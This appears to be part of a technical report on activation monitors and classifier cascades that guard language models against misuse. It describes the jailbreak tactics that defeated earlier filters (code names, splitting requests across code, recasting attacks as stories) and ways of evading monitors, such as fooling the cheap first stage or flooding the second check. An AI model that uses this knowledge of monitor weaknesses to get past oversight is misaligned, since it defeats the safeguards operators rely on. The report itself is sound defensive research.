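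The monitor's share of the computation also falls sharply if it scores only one token. For a 1,000-token prompt, the model performs about 16 trillion operations, and computing a full-covariance distance for the last token at all 32 layers adds less than 0.01%. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting scores only the last token and uses diagonal distances, which need fewer operations, so its arithmetic stays far below 0.1% of the total.

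Some monitors need more compute because they run the model again. Min and colleagues note that LLMScan, an earlier detector, needs extra passes through the model that take seconds, which is too slow for a chat service.

### Why moving activations can cost more

An H100 can do roughly 300 calculations in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory. A linear probe does about one calculation per byte of activation, so it spends nearly all its time reading. This matters little if the probe runs on the same chip right after the model computes the activation, but much more if the software first copies the activation to another machine.

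Suppose a server processes 25,000 prompt tokens a second. Copying the activations from all 32 layers would move about 6.6 GB a second, and storing a day's worth would take about 570 terabytes. Storing one 4-byte score per token would take less than 9 GB a day. It is therefore better to compute the score next to the model and discard the activations, keeping them only for flagged inputs and a random sample used to refit the baseline.

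The baseline also takes up memory. The covariance matrices for 32 layers have 537 million entries, or about 2.1 GB at 4 bytes each, while the model's weights take 16 GB at 2 bytes each. During generation, the chip reads all the weights at every step, so reading these matrices too increases the data read by about 13%, twice the percentage increase in arithmetic.

*RangeAD* (2026) describes an anomaly detector for neural networks in general that avoids most of this overhead. It scores inputs by comparing the network's activations with their normal ranges as the network runs, which adds negligible time. The method needs no covariance matrix, but because it checks each activation separately, it can miss an unusual combination of normal values.

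Training can be the most expensive stage. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) describes an attempt to train probes on prompts of up to a million tokens. With 4,096 entries per activation, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt would take about 8 GB. The researchers couldn't fit the whole dataset in their chips' memory and had to keep swapping parts of it in and out. Training cost 22 times as much as on short prompts. An operator who fits an anomaly baseline can avoid some of this expense by updating averages and covariances one activation at a time, without storing the earlier ones.

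### Updating a score token by token

The monitor can score a prompt once, at the end of prefill, but the model generates its answer one token at a time. Rescoring the whole answer after every token would waste compute, so the monitor needs a score it can update from the newest activation and a few stored numbers.

The simplest such score is the highest token score so far, but one odd token can set it off. A moving average is steadier:

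$$m_t = \alpha\, s_t + (1-\alpha)\, m_{t-1}$$

Here s is the new token's score, m is the running average, and α sets the weight of the newest token. With α = 0.5 and a starting value of 0, a single high score and a run of high scores give different results:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token scores, one spike | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moving average | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
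| Token scores, sustained rise | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Moving average | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the spike doesn't trigger an alarm, but the sustained rise triggers one at the third token. The software stores only one number between tokens. A true average over the last 16 tokens would require storing 16 scores, which is why Anthropic's researchers trained their probe with a 16-token window but switched to a moving average for live use.

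Even a weighted average over the whole text can be updated this way. In an attention probe, a learned score a decides how much weight each token's value v receives. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives the update:

$$Z_{\text{new}} = Z_{\text{old}} + e^{a}, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{old}} + \frac{e^{a}}{Z_{\text{new}}}\,(v - A_{\text{old}})$$

A is the weighted average so far and Z is the total weight. The probe needs only these two numbers for each attention head, no matter how long the text gets.

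A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, suits an attack that makes many tokens slightly unusual:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + s_t - k)$$

If token scores average 0 on clean text and k is 0.5, the total usually stays near zero. If an attack raises the average score to 1, the total grows by about 0.5 per token and reaches 10 after about 20 tokens, even if no single token stands out. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM in a monitor that is fitted only to an agent's successful runs and takes about 200 microseconds per step. The monitor reads logs of the agent's behaviour, though the paper acknowledges that activations work better for anyone who has access to them. With CUSUM, a long conversation about a harmless but unfamiliar topic will also eventually raise an alarm, because the topic makes many tokens slightly unusual.

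Partial answers also pose a problem for supervised probes. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns into instructions for a weapon. If labels apply to whole answers, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout the shared paragraph. Anthropic's researchers reduced this problem by giving more weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. An anomaly baseline doesn't have this problem because it uses no labels.

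Activation probes also produce scores sooner than a separate text classifier, because they can run while the model is still producing a token. The classifier can only process the token afterwards.

### Using a cheap check to decide when to use an expensive one

Few operators would want to block requests on a probe's word alone, and running a second language model on all traffic is expensive. A cascade combines the two. The cheap check gives every request a score s, and two thresholds determine what happens next:

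$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{send to the second check} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{block} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

If the first check costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and a share f of requests reaches the second, the average cost is

$$c = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

Suppose the first check adds 0.1% to the model's compute and the second adds 25%. Sending 5% of requests to the second check adds 1.35% in total, and sending 20% adds 5.1%. Almost all of the added compute comes from the second check, so reducing the first check's compute saves very little. Improving the first check's accuracy saves much more, because fewer harmless requests reach the second check.

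Many cascades have no upper threshold, so they never block a request on the first score alone. A harmless request is then blocked only if both checks wrongly flag it. If the first check flags 5% of harmless requests and the second flags 1% of those, the overall false positive rate is 0.05%, which is far more manageable at realistic attack rates. But an attack gets through if either check misses it. If each check catches 95% of the attacks that reach it, the cascade catches about 90%.

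*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also describes a way to choose the two thresholds. The software starts by sending every labelled validation example to the second check. It then returns examples to the first check, taking them from either the lowest or the highest scores, whichever adds less error for each call saved. This gives the lowest error available for each number of calls to the second check. An operator could meet an exact budget by switching at random between two pairs of thresholds, but an attacker could then repeat a request until it got the more lenient pair.

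### How accuracy rises with cost

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), compared monitors that need little compute to detect prompts about biological weapons. They trained the monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, and tested them on jailbreaks, including some written by people. They measured accuracy by averaging the true positive rate over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, weighting each tenfold range equally. Unlike ordinary AUROC, this measure focuses on thresholds that an operator might use.

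| Monitor | Extra compute | Accuracy compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Worse than one costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Copy of the model's last layer, retrained | 4.25% | About the same as one costing 25% |

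The compute figures for the first two probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. The two probes that use the least compute differ only in how they combine tokens, and this determined whether they did better or worse than a small language model. Retraining more than one layer brought no clear gain.

Cunningham and colleagues then used each monitor as the first stage of a cascade, with a classifier as large as the protected model as the second stage. The moving-average probe and the retrained layer both cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing accuracy. The moving-average probe was the best first stage below 5% of the large classifier's compute.

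Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The researchers attribute this to the two stages making different mistakes, so that a low first threshold removes more of the second stage's false alarms than of its correct ones. They warn that this may not hold against an attacker. If an attacker can reliably fool the weak first stage, their inputs never reach the stronger second stage, and the study did not test direct attacks on the probes.

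### The Gemini probes and long prompts

Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short, and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made these long prompts by placing a request before, after or inside large amounts of public code.

A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones. If 50 malicious tokens each score 10 in a million-token prompt and the rest score 0, the average is 0.0005. An attention probe missed 88% of attacks in long prompts. It can learn to give relevant tokens more weight, but a million irrelevant tokens with small weights can still outweigh 50 important ones.

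The researchers' remedy, MultiMax, replaces the average with a maximum:

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\; (v_h \cdot y_j)$$

Here y_j is token j's activation after passing through a small network, and v_h is a direction learned during training. Each of the H heads takes the highest score of any token along its direction, and the probe adds up these scores. In the example, the maximum is 10 however much code surrounds the malicious tokens.

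| Classifier | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with an average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Probe with 10-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

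MultiMax detects the attacks but raises too many false alarms, because in a million-token prompt each head has a million chances to produce a spuriously high score. A version with 20 heads flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. For further tests, the researchers chose a compromise that takes a weighted average within every run of ten tokens and then uses the highest of these averages. It performed almost as well as the probe trained on long prompts, without the 22-fold training cost.

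An anomaly detector has the same problem, and it is trained without labels showing which odd tokens are harmless. The best protection is probably to set separate thresholds for short and long inputs, using clean examples of each length.

#### The cascade

The comparison used a weighted error rate. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless question about security counted less than a miss. The probe with 10-token windows had an error of 2.64% and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, had an error of 2.04%.

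A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of its cost. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost. These results support using a cascade, but the exact gain is uncertain because the confidence intervals of most of the options overlap and the researchers chose the best cascade using the test results.

The savings are also hard to check because the paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If those prompts were of average length, the cascade would cost about 1/12 or 1/33 as much as Flash. It could cost 1/50 as much only if they were shorter than average.

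No method worked well against deliberate evasion. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the probe with 10-token windows missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Google DeepMind reports that its findings informed the probes it now runs in Gemini, but it doesn't present them as a solution to adaptive attacks.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's cascade guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first generation checked prompts and answers separately, and attackers exploited this. Some split a question into pieces and hid them among the functions of a computer program. Others had the model use code names, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the answer looked harmless without the prompt.

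Anthropic first replaced the two filters with one classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together. In tests by hired attackers, this cut the rate of serious jailbreaks by about half, but it needed 50% more compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, reports how the researchers brought the cost down. The final system works like this:

1. A linear probe reads the activations at every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each token and keeps a moving average of its scores.
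2. If the average exceeds a threshold, the software sends the conversation to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The software combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

4. If the combined score is too high, the software stops the answer.

Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 conversations written by attackers, the probe agreed less with the text classifiers than they did with each other. The probe let through about 1.4% of these attacks when it read every layer, and did worse when it read fewer. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it block anything alone.

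| System | Relative compute | Traffic flagged | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cascade of two language models | 28 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Cascade that starts with the probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

In December 2025, the final system ran on real traffic for a month without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At 10 million requests a day, that would be about 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals. Anthropic compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% it published for its first-generation system, but the two intermediate systems flagged slightly less than the final one, so the probe mainly reduced computing cost.

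Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra compute, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. The 1% figure applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4, a larger model than the Sonnet 4.5 used in the trial. The second classifier uses the same amount of compute whichever model it protects, so it probably adds a larger percentage to a smaller model's compute.

#### What the attackers found

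Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to find one strategy that would get the final system to answer eight forbidden questions in detail. They found one serious jailbreak, meaning an attack that worked on more than five of the eight, and it took 30 hours. Nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight.

This is strong evidence that the system is hard to break, but much weaker evidence that it is harder to break than the others. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. No one in the paid programme found a strategy that worked on all eight questions against the earlier cascade of two language models either, but experts outside the programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

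### An anomaly score as the first stage

The Gemini and Anthropic probes are supervised. Researchers trained them on labelled examples of the attacks the probes were meant to catch, so their accuracy is not evidence of how well a detector fitted only to normal activations would do.

Some of the engineering carries over to anomaly detection. A detector can reuse activations the model has already computed, update its score with each token and send doubtful cases to a second check. The second check is particularly useful because it makes false alarms less disruptive. In a cascade, a harmless but unusual request takes some extra compute and a short delay, but the user still gets an answer if the request passes the second check. There should be no upper threshold above which the cascade blocks a request without that check, since even an extremely unusual input may be harmless.

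Even a perfect second check can't catch harmful replies that the first stage misses. In Chen and colleagues' tests on larger models, LearnedMask-LoRA missed an average of 38% of harmful replies at a 5% false positive rate.

An operator can catch more anomalies by lowering the threshold, but this sends more traffic to the second check. If running that check on all traffic would add 25% to the model's compute, running it on 20% of traffic adds 5%, and running it on half adds 12.5%. Beyond some point, it is simpler to run the second check on everything.

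Benign shifts in traffic also make the amount of compute needed unpredictable. Suppose the monitor normally sends 5% of requests to the second check, and then a fifth of the traffic moves to an unfamiliar topic. If the monitor flags 62% of the requests on that topic, as FreqMask-KM did on Gemma, the share sent to the second check rises to 16.4%, and the compute it needs more than triples. The operator needs either spare capacity or a rule for what to do when the second check falls behind. If the rule is to let requests through unchecked, an attacker could send a flood of strange but harmless requests to get a harmful one through.

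For these reasons, an anomaly score seems more useful alongside a supervised probe than in place of one. The software could send a request to the second check if either score is high. If the probe already passes on 5.5% of traffic and the anomaly score adds another 1%, the second check runs about 18% more often, and the anomaly score might catch attacks that the probe's labels don't cover. Anthropic's weighted sum can't be used directly here, because a probe's output estimates the odds of harm and a distance does not. Converting a distance into such an estimate would require labelled attacks.

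The second check has to suit the threat as well. A classifier trained to recognise weapons questions will probably pass a prompt with a backdoor trigger that looks like a typing error. Functional attribution might recognise the trigger, but it takes about 26 seconds per answer. Checking 1% of 10 million daily requests would occupy about 30 H100s around the clock, and each checked request would be delayed by half a minute or more. That delay may be acceptable when an agent is about to transfer money, but not in ordinary chat.

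### Monitors in use in late 2026

The largest AI companies now routinely monitor activations to guard against misuse. Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) says that two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, run with new "activation classifiers". These check for sensitive subjects and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. According to NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue, which would make the system a cascade.

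The GPT-5.6 card also shows that monitoring can inconvenience users even when it takes little compute. OpenAI says that Sol's safeguards against cyberattacks block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and that they can interfere with harmless work. Users whose prompts are blocked can retry them on a less capable model.

NeuralTrust also reports that Anthropic screens cyber requests to Claude Opus 5 with a probe followed by a language-model classifier. It says these safeguards let users search for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to need to search compiled programs. A supervised classifier can learn this rule from examples, but an anomaly detector can't, because the rule depends on what Anthropic has decided to allow, and both kinds of request may be equally common.

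These safeguards mostly concern what users ask for, and companies seem to have made less use of activations to catch a model that misbehaves on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra builds on the GPT-5.6 safeguards against cyber misuse, including the activation classifiers. But to catch Astra's own unauthorised actions, OpenAI describes classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. Two days later, Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quoted OpenAI, which had acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor, as saying that it would need to strengthen its monitoring. OpenAI named activation monitoring as one of the ideas it might integrate.

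It is unclear whether any company runs an unsupervised detector on live activations. The monitors that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have described target specific kinds of misuse. Labelled examples of these exist, so a supervised probe is the natural choice. A company could be running an anomaly detector alongside these monitors without announcing it, since publishing the details would help attackers evade it.
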